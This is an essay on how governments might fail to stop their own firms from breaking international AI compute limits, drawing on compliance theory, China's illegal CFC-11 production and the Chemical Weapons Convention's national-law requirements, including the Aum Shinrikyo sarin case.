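# When governments cannot stop their own firms and citizens from breaking international AI limits

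## How a government can break an agreement it means to keep

International agreements bind states, but companies and private citizens carry out much of the activity those agreements try to limit. In AI, private firms train most of the leading models, on chips they own or rent. An AI limit (a rule in an international agreement that caps or bans some AI development) would therefore depend on how well each government controls its own firms and citizens.

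Suppose a state joins such an agreement in good faith, bans large training runs, registers its data centres and hires inspectors. One of its firms spreads a run over several sites, books the computing time under the names of smaller customers, and finishes a model well above the limit before any official hears of it. Nobody in the government wanted the model, but a rival government that learns of it has to guess whether the state failed to notice the run, chose to ignore it or paid for it.

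The firm's secret run is an involuntary breach, meaning a violation by people or firms under a state's jurisdiction that their government tried, or would have tried, to prevent. Deliberate cheating is a violation that a government orders, supports or knowingly allows.

### What an AI limit would restrict

As of December 2026, no international limit on frontier AI (the most capable models) is in force, though there are proposals, some of them detailed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight of these proposals and finds that most rely on controlling hardware. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make those chips or the machines that produce them. The measures include a registry of chip locations, inspectors inside data centres, official approval before a training run, and know-your-customer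 checks, which require cloud providers to find out who is really renting their computers.

Besides chips and training runs, an agreement could restrict research, because better algorithms lower the amount of computation a dangerous model needs. It could also restrict model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run and modify the model.

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Four of the eight proposals would make training illegal above a compute threshold. By Koopmanschap and Barten's tally, Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and Aguirre at 10^27, as do Miotti and colleagues. Three of the four add a lower band in which training is legal only under a licence or monitoring, starting at 10^22 FLOP for Scher and colleagues and at 10^25 for Aguirre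 and for Miotti and colleagues. Scher and colleagues would also ban further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 FLOP, so that a firm could not escape the limit by starting from somebody else's weights.

The highest ban has a compute threshold a thousand times that of the lowest, and this difference greatly affects who could commit a breach. If one Nvidia H100, a chip that analysts use as a unit for comparing clusters, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a thousand of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A hundred thousand would need more than nine months to reach 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can still find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, chiefly by satellite, if nobody is trying to hide them. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. A government that accepts the strictest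 of these bans is therefore promising to control many possible violators in ordinary-looking buildings.

The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China, for example, would each check that the other enforces the rules at home.

### Promises a leader cannot deliver

The idea that a state can break an agreement against its will predates the AI debate. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) described international bargaining as a game played at two tables. A leader negotiates with foreign governments at one and with domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups at the other, and a deal holds only if the parties at both accept it. Putnam therefore distinguished two ways of breaking a deal. In voluntary defection, a self-interested state reneges on a contract that no one can enforce, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In involuntary defection, a negotiator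 is "unable to deliver on a promise because of failed ratification".

Most of Putnam's examples concern legislatures and coalitions. Congress refused to approve a customs reform that American negotiators had conceded in the Kennedy Round of trade talks. Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not deliver what he had promised President Nixon on textiles. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the other leaders worried less about Jimmy Carter's honesty than about whether he could get an unpopular energy policy adopted at home, and the Americans worked hard to persuade them that he could. Putnam thought such doubts can be as fatal to cooperation as the fear of being cheated.

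This problem is broader than a failure to police private actors. Still, Putnam used "ratification" loosely, for any domestic process needed to endorse or implement a deal, and one example comes close to the secret training run. A debtor government agrees on austerity with the International Monetary Fund, and the country's trade unions, which the government does not command, then undo the agreement by withholding the cooperation that the programme needs.

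The unions, though, refuse openly, so their government knows whom it has to win over and can bargain with them or warn its partners early. A firm that trains a model in secret gives no such notice, and its own government may be the last to find out. *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida 1996) turns Putnam's metaphor into a formal model in which failed ratification depends on incomplete information about what domestic actors want. Negotiators who knew those preferences exactly would not bring home a deal that was sure to fail. The gap in knowledge is larger with an AI limit, because a government would need to know which firms object to the rule and which of them have enough chips to ignore it.

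### Why states fall short: management or enforcement

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that when states break agreements, they usually don't mean to, and that wilful violation is rare. They admitted that nobody can prove this with statistics. It is hard to know, for example, how to score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but consistently respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They offered the claim as a working assumption because states take great care over what they sign, bureaucracies follow rules by habit, and constantly recalculating the national interest takes a lot of time and effort.

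If states mostly mean to comply, something else has to explain their lapses. Chayes and Chayes gave three causes:

- **Ambiguous terms.** Negotiators cannot foresee every case, and they sometimes paper over a dispute with words that each side reads in its own way. More detail helps only up to a point, because precise rules create loopholes.
- **Limited capacity.** A government may lack the money, staff or technical knowledge to carry out what it promised.
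- **Time lags.** Large economic or social changes take years, so a snapshot taken early can make a willing state look like a violator.

Capacity matters most for AI. Chayes and Chayes contrasted two sorts of treaty. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests concerned something that only states do, and even a poor state can refrain from it. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide also binds states, but it aims to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, and to do that the state has to build a whole domestic system of rules and inspections. In most countries, an AI limit would resemble the sulphur dioxide treaty. Wealthy states can also fail to control their firms. After the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq discovered that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two states that presumably had both the will and the means to stop such exports.

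If this diagnosis is right, the remedies are clearer rules, technical and financial help, open reporting and patient settlement of disputes. Scholars call this approach the management school, and it also accepts imperfect compliance. Chayes and Chayes thought treaty partners tolerate some breaches, much as police tolerate drivers who go a little over the speed limit. This happened even in arms control. After the Soviet Union built a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, the United States never seriously pursued withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

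Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states have a good record of compliance but disputed what it proves. They described a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the under-rehearsed orchestras play easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they mostly choose ones they can keep without much trouble. A fair comparison of treaties must therefore consider their depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

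The argument that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement uses a simple model of two states that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent. As the agreed cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A cut of 5 per cent holds if a state that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and with the values in the example, even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

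Downs and colleagues reviewed the arms control record and found much of it shallow. The SALT II agreement, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. They granted that some later treaties made deep cuts without much enforcement, but those came as the Soviet system was falling apart, which makes it hard to say what the states would have done otherwise. Governments broke an earlier ambitious treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a ceiling of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth. These breaches were deliberate, so technical assistance would not have prevented them.

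The two schools predict different causes of breaches under a demanding AI limit. The management school would expect most breaches to come from unclear rules about what counts as one training run, regulators without enough engineers, and the years it takes to register existing chips. It would advise partners to expect these problems and help each other fix them. The enforcement school would reply that a training ban starting at 10^24 FLOP requires about as much change from governments as any treaty does, so good compliance with less demanding treaties is no guide to how they would behave. It would expect governments to start cheating unless they feared a penalty larger than what they could gain by it.

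The selection argument is hard to answer, and it weakens the case for expecting an AI limit to hold because most treaties do. But its model covers only states that decide whether to cheat, so it leaves out involuntary breaches like the one by the invented firm. The threat of punishment can still push a lazy government to spend more on inspectors. Once a government is doing everything it can, a harsher penalty prevents no further breaches and gives the government a reason to leave the agreement. (A rival that cannot tell which situation it faces has a harder problem, which game theorists have modeled separately.) Depth also affects firms directly. The more profitable a forbidden AI model would be, the more a company gains by hiding it, so firms have the most reason to defy the treaties that most need honest governments.

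The tolerance for violations that Chayes and Chayes describe may not extend to AI limits. The United States could tolerate the Krasnoyarsk radar because one radar did not upset the strategic balance. Chayes and Chayes expected less tolerance where states risk more by relying on each other's compliance. If an AI limit is meant to stop anyone from building a certain kind of model, one breach may defeat its purpose.

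### Does expecting to default keep states from joining?

A government that doubts it can control its firms has to decide whether to sign an agreement at all. One view is that leaders sign anyway, because promises are easy to make. For *No False Promises* (2017), Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor put the question to 95 members of the American policy elite. The group included former members of Congress, trade negotiators, senior officials, business executives and people from interest groups, and averaged 22 years of relevant experience.

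Each participant read about a trade agreement that benefits a country more as more countries join and comply. A random half read that an independent mechanism would promptly punish any country that broke the rules, and the other half read that the agreement had no formal means of punishment. Participants rated how likely they were to sign on a five-step scale. The researchers then told them there was a 50 per cent chance that their country would be unable to meet its obligations, reminded them that default could hurt its credibility, and asked again.

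After the warning, the number of participants who put their chance of signing above 60 per cent fell from 61 of 95 to 36, and the average chance fell by about 15 percentage points. Surprisingly, the drop was only about 3 points larger in the group with a formal punishment clause, a difference too small to separate from chance. Participants seemed to fear consequences that no clause specified, perhaps a damaged reputation or informal retaliation. Consistent with this, participants who were more patient, meaning more willing to wait a month for a larger cash prize, reacted more strongly. This last result is only a correlation, because patience cannot be assigned at random.

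An even chance of default is a very large risk, which the researchers chose so that a small sample would show an effect. The study sampled Americans and asked about trade. The warning didn't say why default was likely, so participants may have pictured a hostile Congress, and nothing in the scenario suggested a disobedient company. Even so, the drop is moderate for so large a risk, and more than a third of the group were still likely to sign.

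The result suggests that doubts about compliance could weaken an AI limit before any breach occurs. A government unsure it can control its own laboratories may stay out of the agreement, or may insist on terms loose enough that it is unlikely to break them. Removing the penalties from the text would probably not reassure it much. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether states can meet the commitment.

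### What a state owes when a private firm does the harm

International law does not normally treat the conduct of private persons as the conduct of their state. A state is responsible for its own organs and for anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, a test that is hard to apply to AI developers with close government ties. International law does not always bind firms directly either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that international human rights law places duties on states, so private developers have no obligation under it to take precautions against existential threats from AI.

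These two rules could leave nobody responsible for a harmful act. The duty of due diligence partly closes this gap by requiring a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harmful acts by private persons. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, explained the duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state is responsible if it did not take "all measures which were within its power" to prevent significant harm, but not merely because the harm occurred.

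The court applied this directly to companies. Some governments had argued that they could not be held responsible for the emissions of private firms. The court replied that the question does not arise, because a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* points to another passage, in which the court read a duty under the Paris Agreement as also covering the activities of private actors. On the law of the sea, the United Nations court added that the standard becomes stricter as the activity becomes riskier, and that it also depends on what each state is able to do.

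Advisory opinions do not bind states the way judgments do, and this one concerns the climate, so it applies to AI only by analogy. On that analogy, if the government in the invented example registered its data centres, staffed its inspectorate and followed up warnings, it may have met its duty even though it failed to stop the firm's run. If it passed the ban and never hired anybody to enforce it, the government itself breached its duty of due diligence. A dangerous technology and a rich, capable state would both raise the standard.

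The drafters of an AI limit could go beyond due diligence and have each state guarantee the result. Any training run above the threshold on its territory would then count as a violation by the state, whatever its officials did. Rivals could check compliance without studying the state's efforts to enforce the limit. But an honest government would be in violation whenever one firm evaded its controls, and the experiment on American elites suggests that governments which foresee this will be slower to sign. A duty of due diligence is fairer to honest governments, but a dishonest one can exploit it by pretending to enforce the limit while a favoured firm carries on.

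### What export controls can and cannot show

No international AI limit is in force, so there is no record of governments keeping or breaking one. The closest evidence on AI comes mostly from export controls, national laws that require permission to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The main example is the American controls on advanced chips bound for China. The United States wrote those rules alone, and China never accepted them. The Chinese government therefore isn't breaking a promise when a Chinese company evades the controls, and it has no obligation to the United States to try to stop the company.

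Export controls therefore show how well a willing government can police its own firms, middlemen and chips when evading the rules is profitable. They do not show how the government of the country receiving the chips would behave if it had signed an agreement and had its own reasons to want it kept. A treaty could be easier or harder to enforce than export controls. Smuggling ought to be harder than it is now, because governments on both sides of the border would be trying to stop it. But each government would also have to stop its own companies from training models at home on legally bought chips, which export controls have never attempted.

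## Banned ozone-destroying gas made by factories in eastern China

China had agreed to the ban on the gas CFC-11, unlike the American chip controls, but some Chinese factories broke it for several years. CFC-11 is a chlorofluorocarbon, a gas that carries chlorine up to the ozone layer. Manufacturers once used it as a refrigerant and to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, required all countries to end production by 2010, and countries reported almost no production to the United Nations from 2006 on.

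China had good reasons to comply. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, phased out CFCs on schedule and received the largest share of the fund through which industrialised countries pay for other countries to switch away from ozone-depleting substances (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). Its regulators held about 50 licensed producers of these substances to strict quotas and inspected them often.

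### How scientists located the source

CFC-11 keeps leaking from old foam and equipment after production ends. Scientists had expected its concentration in the air to fall faster as this leftover stock, called the bank, emptied. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that it fell more slowly after 2012. At remote measuring sites, the concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by about 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017. Using these readings and a simple model of the atmosphere, the team estimated that annual emissions averaged 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or 25 ± 13 per cent.

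A slower decline might also mean that the atmosphere was destroying less of the gas. In the team's three-dimensional simulations, changes in circulation could account for up to half of the calculated rise in emissions. Other measurements pointed to new emissions north of the equator. Air mixes slowly between the hemispheres, so a gas released mainly in the north stays more concentrated there, and the difference between the hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn levels of CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Old foam was an unlikely source, because the CFC-11 stored in it would have had to escape twice as fast as 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

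Hawaii is too far from China for measurements there to show which province the gas came from. In May 2019 a team that included Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol published an analysis of air from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to detect separate plumes of pollution from the mainland. When a plume pushed a reading above the background level, the researchers used weather data to work out where the air had been. A single plume could have come from many places, so they used years of readings to estimate which pattern of emissions best matched the measurements. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers estimate that annual emissions were around 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a wide margin of error of ± 4,000 tonnes. The increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the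 provinces around them, and made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Few stations covered the rest of Asia, Africa or South America, so nobody could say where the remainder came from.

### What the foam makers admitted

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a non-governmental organisation, had already looked for the firms in 2018 by approaching Chinese foam companies undercover, partly online. Of the 21 producers its investigators spoke to, 18 confirmed using CFC-11, according to Plastics Today's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018). The 18 came from ten provinces, and EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded from talks with executives that the practice was common across the industry.

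Firms used CFC-11 mainly because it was cheaper. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"* reports one company's estimate that it cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne less than HCFC-141b, the legal substitute. Several firms also thought it made better foam. Offenders risked confiscation and a fine of between 5,000 and 1 million yuan. One factory kept a stock of the legal chemical "just for show" on inspection days. Another company's representative said local officers phoned ahead to tell the factory to shut. Producers of the gas also moved their sites often.

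Environmental policy may have created the demand for the banned gas. Yang reports EIA's hypothesis that China's stricter fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, together with the phase-out from 2013 of HCFC-141b, a substitute for the banned gas, raised the substitute's price and led foam makers to return to the banned gas.

EIA did not interview a random sample, and people who trade in an illegal chemical may exaggerate how common its use is. *Montreal Protocol Must Adapt Fast to Crack Down on Illegal Ozone-Killer CFCs* (EIA, 2018) reported that laboratory tests later confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated. The tests established that those firms used the gas, but not how widely it was used. EIA estimated Chinese emissions at 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year, above the 7,000 tonnes of extra emissions implied by the Korean and Japanese readings, though those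 readings covered only the east of the country.

### China's response

China's environment ministry initially responded by promising to punish offenders and announcing an inspection, China Daily's *Ministry reiterates zero-tolerance toward use of banned ozone-depleting substance* reported. At a treaty meeting in Vienna in July 2018, however, the Chinese delegation accused EIA of making "baseless accusations" with data from unreliable sources. By then, officials had followed up on 19 firms that EIA had identified. They had found no evidence of CFC-11 at nine, were awaiting test results for one and were still investigating the other nine. In a letter to the *Guardian* that August, summarised in EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the Chinese embassy in London said that 12 of the firms were clean, one was positive and six were unresolved. It added that the authorities had caught two other enterprises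 making CFCs.

Inspectors then visited 1,172 companies in a nationwide campaign between August and October 2018 and found CFC-11 in materials at ten of them. They also closed two illegal production sites, which Cooling Post placed in Liaoning and Henan, and seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas. The authorities punished four companies for using it. In November China told the other parties that its monitoring system for ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak". Yet when the analysis of the Korean and Japanese air came out the next May, a centre under the environment ministry called significant consumption of CFC-11 in China "impossible", Hou (2019) reported in *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*. The centre relied on the inspections and on an industry association's calculation that purchases of legal foaming agents matched the country's foam output.

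Neither argument is strong. One firm had told EIA that exporters could label CFC-11 mixtures as HCFC-141b, and if the association's figures came from what companies declared, mislabelling of that kind would balance the books. As for the inspections, fewer than 1 per cent of the companies tested positive, against 18 of EIA's 21. Some of that gap must come from EIA's choice of firms, but the campaign also began after two months of bad publicity, in an industry where some factories reportedly got warnings. The 29.9 tonnes equal less than two days of the extra emissions from eastern China. (A seizure measures only what is on a site that day, so it can't reveal how much the site made in a year.)

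The government's next steps were more convincing. In a second campaign in 2019, officers tested products with portable detectors, and the government set up a hotline that paid informants. In September 2019, the ministry closed an odd gap in the law by issuing an opinion clarifying that "production without a permit" covered substances China had already phased out. New testing standards followed, and a 2024 amendment raised the penalties substantially. The ministry's centre also said that China might begin building stations in 2021 to measure ozone-depleting gases in the air.

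### The emissions fall back

By then the air had begun to clear. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. A companion study of the Korean and Japanese readings found a fall in eastern China too. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two measuring networks, sets the results side by side:

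| Period | Global emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (global figure: to 2017 or 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Much of the uncertainty in the global figures comes from not knowing exactly how long the gas survives in the atmosphere. An error in that lifetime would affect every year's figure alike, so the changes from year to year are better known than the levels.

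Montzka and colleagues thought the probable cause was increased enforcement in China and elsewhere. The timing leaves some doubt about how much the inspections achieved. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce CFC-12 alongside it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China suggest that CFC-11 production declined during 2017 and 2018, so the decline may have started before the first paper appeared in May 2018. If it did, fear of exposure cannot explain how it began, although the Chinese authorities had been making some seizures all along.

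Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global fall in emissions, and scientists still have not identified the other regions involved. The factories also made more gas than was emitted, because most of it stays in the foam for years. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production worldwide was 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. Inspectors found only three production sites, all small and underground, which Yang takes as a sign that there was no widespread return to CFCs. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the atmospheric estimates, and it seems more likely that the inspectors missed most of the producers.

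### Why other governments did not call it cheating

The treaty limits each country's production, no matter who does it, so the hidden factories put China in breach whatever the government intended. China nevertheless avoided formal blame and any penalty. From early on, UN officials treated the producers as criminals and the government as a partner in catching them. UN Environment (2018) called the production "nothing short of an environmental crime" and in the same statement stressed its close collaboration with China.

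No source records why each government accepted this version, but the small sums involved make it easy to believe. At a saving of $150 a tonne, even 100,000 tonnes a year would have saved the foam makers only about $15 million. That is a poor reason for a large state to risk its standing in a treaty under which it received money. CFC-11 also has no significant military use. The foam industry consists of many small and medium-sized firms, which are expensive to inspect, and inspectors could detect the gas only by testing the chemical mixtures into which firms had blended it. Emissions then fell, and foreign scientists could measure the fall without China's help.

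A suspicious rival could have argued that China was deliberately letting production continue. Between 2010 and mid-2018 the authorities had handled 14 cases involving CFC-11 and destroyed 84 tonnes of it, according to Hou, so they knew that somebody was still making it. Yet they kept fines low and did not equip inspectors to test for it. When local officers tip off a factory, it also becomes harder to tell whether the state is unable to stop the production or is choosing to ignore it. Whether China met a standard of due diligence before 2018 is at best debatable, but its actions afterwards look much more like reasonable effort.

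At the Vienna meeting, Samoa's delegate warned that if large producers did not comply, the efforts of small island states "will be wasted", and Japan questioned whether it could keep paying into the fund at the same level. China again came under suspicion when unexpected emissions of another gas, HFC-23, were reported from 2022 onward. In 2024 the parties approved $400,000 to assess sites for new monitoring stations.

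### What changes when the product is an AI model

Outsiders could measure CFC-11 in the air outside China, where the Chinese government could not interfere. They used these measurements to expose the breach and later to confirm that it was ending. A training run releases no gas that a station in another country could sample, and satellites can miss smaller data centres. If a government announced that it had shut down an illegal run, its rivals would therefore have to take much more on trust than other countries did with China.

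The response in the ozone case was also slow. Roughly five years passed between the rise in emissions and the first published warning, and another year or so before emissions returned to their old level. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, because the extra chlorine from this episode will stay below 2.5 per cent of the atmosphere's total if the reductions last. A response that slow could come too late to stop a banned training run, which might take only a month.

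Illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the bank of stored gas, and that gas will keep leaking even though production has stopped. The stock is finite and shrinks as the gas escapes, but anyone who holds the weights of a forbidden AI model can copy them as often as they like, so closing the data centre may do nothing to remove the model.

The comparison with AI is weakest on motive. Other governments could believe in China's innocence partly because it had so little to gain. A frontier model might have great commercial and military value to the state whose firm built it, so that state would have an obvious reason to let the firm continue. Weak inspections and late corrections, which were taken for incompetence in the foam industry, would look far more suspicious with AI.

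The way enforcement failed does carry over to AI. Chinese regulators watched the 50 licensed producers closely, but the breach came from unlicensed sites supplying a scattered industry that regulators watched much less. An AI regulator that concentrates on registered data centres could make the same mistake. If an AI limit makes legal computing scarce and expensive, it will also raise the profit from illegal computing, just as the phase-out of HCFC-141b apparently raised the profit from making a gas that everyone believed was gone.

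## National laws under the chemical weapons ban

China closed a gap in its law against CFC-11 only after the illegal production came to light. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention tried to prevent such gaps by making the treaty require members to pass domestic laws. The convention bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. It has been in force since 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. It is the fullest existing model of a treaty that requires governments to police private persons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections and tracks the national laws.

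### What Article VII requires

The convention's main prohibitions bind states. Article VII extends them to everybody else. Each member state must:

1. forbid people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, to do what the convention forbids states to do, and make it a crime;
2. not permit such activity in any place under its control;
3. apply its criminal law to its own nationals wherever in the world they act;
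4. cooperate with other members and give them legal assistance;
5. set up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and other members, and tell the OPCW which laws it has passed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is more lenient than the Montreal Protocol toward a government acting in good faith. Under the Montreal Protocol, the hidden factories alone put China in breach. A private group that secretly makes nerve agent commits a crime under national law, but its government breaks the convention only if it neglected one of these duties, allowed the activity or took part in it. This is close to a duty of due diligence, except that the treaty specifies in advance the main steps a government must take, and other states can at least check whether the national law exists.

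The third duty covers only natural persons, so a country must prosecute a citizen who makes a chemical weapon abroad but need not prosecute a company that does the same. This matters little for chemical weapons, because prosecutors mainly want the people responsible. With AI, the company owns the chips, signs the leases and keeps the model, so an AI agreement that copied this clause would need to extend it to companies.

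The ban also covers toxic chemicals that are not on any of the convention's lists. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, an unlisted frog toxin. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) recounts the director-general's reply that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people falls under the ban. A compute threshold has no such general rule behind it, so a training run just below the limit is legal whatever the developer wants the model for.

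### Which states have passed the laws

Passing a law is the part of a member's job that outsiders can check most easily, and after almost 29 years about a third of members have not finished it. The OPCW tracks seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state that has neither chemical weapons nor plants it must declare. They are legal definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, jurisdiction over nationals abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a National Authority. In March, the OPCW (2026) reported that 131 members had laws covering all seven measures, 36 had laws covering some, and 26 had no such law or had not reported one.

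The number of members with complete laws was 107 in 2013, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), so it has grown by about two a year. At that pace, the remaining members would need another three decades. Members have made the most progress on the easiest steps. By July 2025, every member except Somalia had named a National Authority, but only 150 reported full criminal penalties for breaking the main prohibitions, and 132 had fully extended their law to nationals abroad.

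Most of the 63 members that lacked complete laws in July 2025 are probably not planning to make chemical weapons. Of these members, 27 were in Africa, 18 in Asia and 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and the other three were Andorra, Iceland and San Marino. The OPCW blames the delays on competing priorities, elections that bring in politicians who have never heard of the convention, poor coordination between ministries, staff turnover and a shortage of legal experts. Of the 27 members that had no reported law at the time, 25 had a draft, though some drafts had been stuck for years.

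This fits the management school's diagnosis, and the patient help it recommends sometimes works. In July 2025 the OPCW invited a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, to its headquarters, and the country had its law two months later.

The governments reported these figures themselves, and some told the OPCW that they had no complete overview of their own laws. A count of laws also does not show whether anybody enforces them.

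National laws also go out of date. In 2019 the members added new substances to the convention's most restricted list, including the Novichok family of nerve agents, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later only 82 members had put the change into national law or had laws that updated automatically. Another 12 were working on it, and the other 99 either had not done so or had not told the OPCW that they had. An AI limit would probably need updating more often, as algorithms improve. National laws that refer directly to the treaty's current threshold would avoid most of this delay.

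### How inspectors check private plants

Chemical companies make and trade many substances that somebody could turn into weapons, so the convention relies on declarations. National law must require firms to report to the country's National Authority, as an OPCW checklist for legislators explains, and the authority passes the information to the OPCW, which selects plants to inspect. Britain's National Authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Under Indian law, refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is an offence, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had counted 393 industry inspections in the country by November 2024.

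The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. It also covers thousands of ordinary plants that make other organic chemicals and might be able to make weapons material. The OPCW (2025) gives these figures in its annual report for 2024:

| Type of plant | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (chemicals with little or no peaceful use) | 28 | 11 |
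| Schedule 2 (some legitimate uses, modest volumes) | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 (made in large commercial quantities) | 374 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 137 |

At this rate, a plant in the last group would be inspected about once every 32 years. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic, about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, and 200 a year in 2024 and 2025. It plans 210 for 2026, but the director-general has warned that travel costs and worsening security may make that impossible.

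Inspectors mostly find faulty paperwork. In 2024 they recommended fuller declarations after 108 of the 200 visits and found issues that needed further attention on 11. Because of errors in the declarations, three visits were to plants that were not subject to inspection. Inspectors took samples for analysis on only six visits.

Trade records should offer another check, because the exporting and importing states both declare the same shipment. Of 807 transfers large enough to require declaration in 2023, 567 showed discrepancies. Two offices can easily record a shipment differently, so a mismatch does not mean that anyone stole or diverted the goods. But when seven in ten shipments do not match, a real diversion is hard to spot. An international registry of AI chips would face the same problem if sellers and buyers reported separately and nobody had the staff to investigate the discrepancies.

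Routine inspections cover only declared plants. For undeclared plants, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" in any other member state at short notice, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. No member has ever requested one, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), so the strongest tool for investigating a suspected secret site is untested.

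Syria shows how much a state can keep off the register. It joined the ban in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals, but the Assad government hid other parts of its programme. Inspectors had doubts for years, most of which the government never resolved. Since that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW has said that more than 100 locations may have been involved. Syria's government cheated deliberately, but a private group can also avoid routine inspections by keeping its work off the register.

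### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known private chemical weapons programme arose in Japan, a rich country with a capable police force. Aum Shinrikyo, the religious group that ran it, was led by Shoko Asahara, who preached that the end of the world was near. The group recruited trained scientists, bought chemicals and equipment through companies it controlled, and first made the nerve agent sarin in 1993. It built a plant at its compound near Mount Fuji to produce sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked as planned.

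On 27 June 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto, near housing for judges who were hearing a land dispute involving the group. Eight people died, one of them years later, and hundreds fell ill. On 20 March 1995, the group released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

Japan signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but did not ratify it until September 1995, and the convention did not enter into force until April 1997. Neither attack breached it, and Japan was not yet obliged to have the laws that Article VII requires.

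The police knew a good deal before the Tokyo attack. Within about a week of the Matsumoto attack, chemists had identified the poison as sarin, but suspicion fell on a local man who kept chemicals at home and whose wife was among the victims. That July, residents near the compound complained of foul fumes. Investigators traced purchases of chemicals to companies linked to the group, and in November forensic scientists found sarin residues in soil from near the compound. When the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the finding on 1 January 1995, the group destroyed most of its stock and disguised the plant. After members of the group kidnapped a man in Tokyo, police prepared a large raid for 22 March. The group expected the raid and attacked the subway two days earlier, hoping to disrupt the investigation.

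No Japanese law made it a crime to manufacture sarin. Three separate police forces covered Matsumoto, Aum's compound and Tokyo. Police were also cautious because Aum was a registered religious corporation that accused its critics of persecution.

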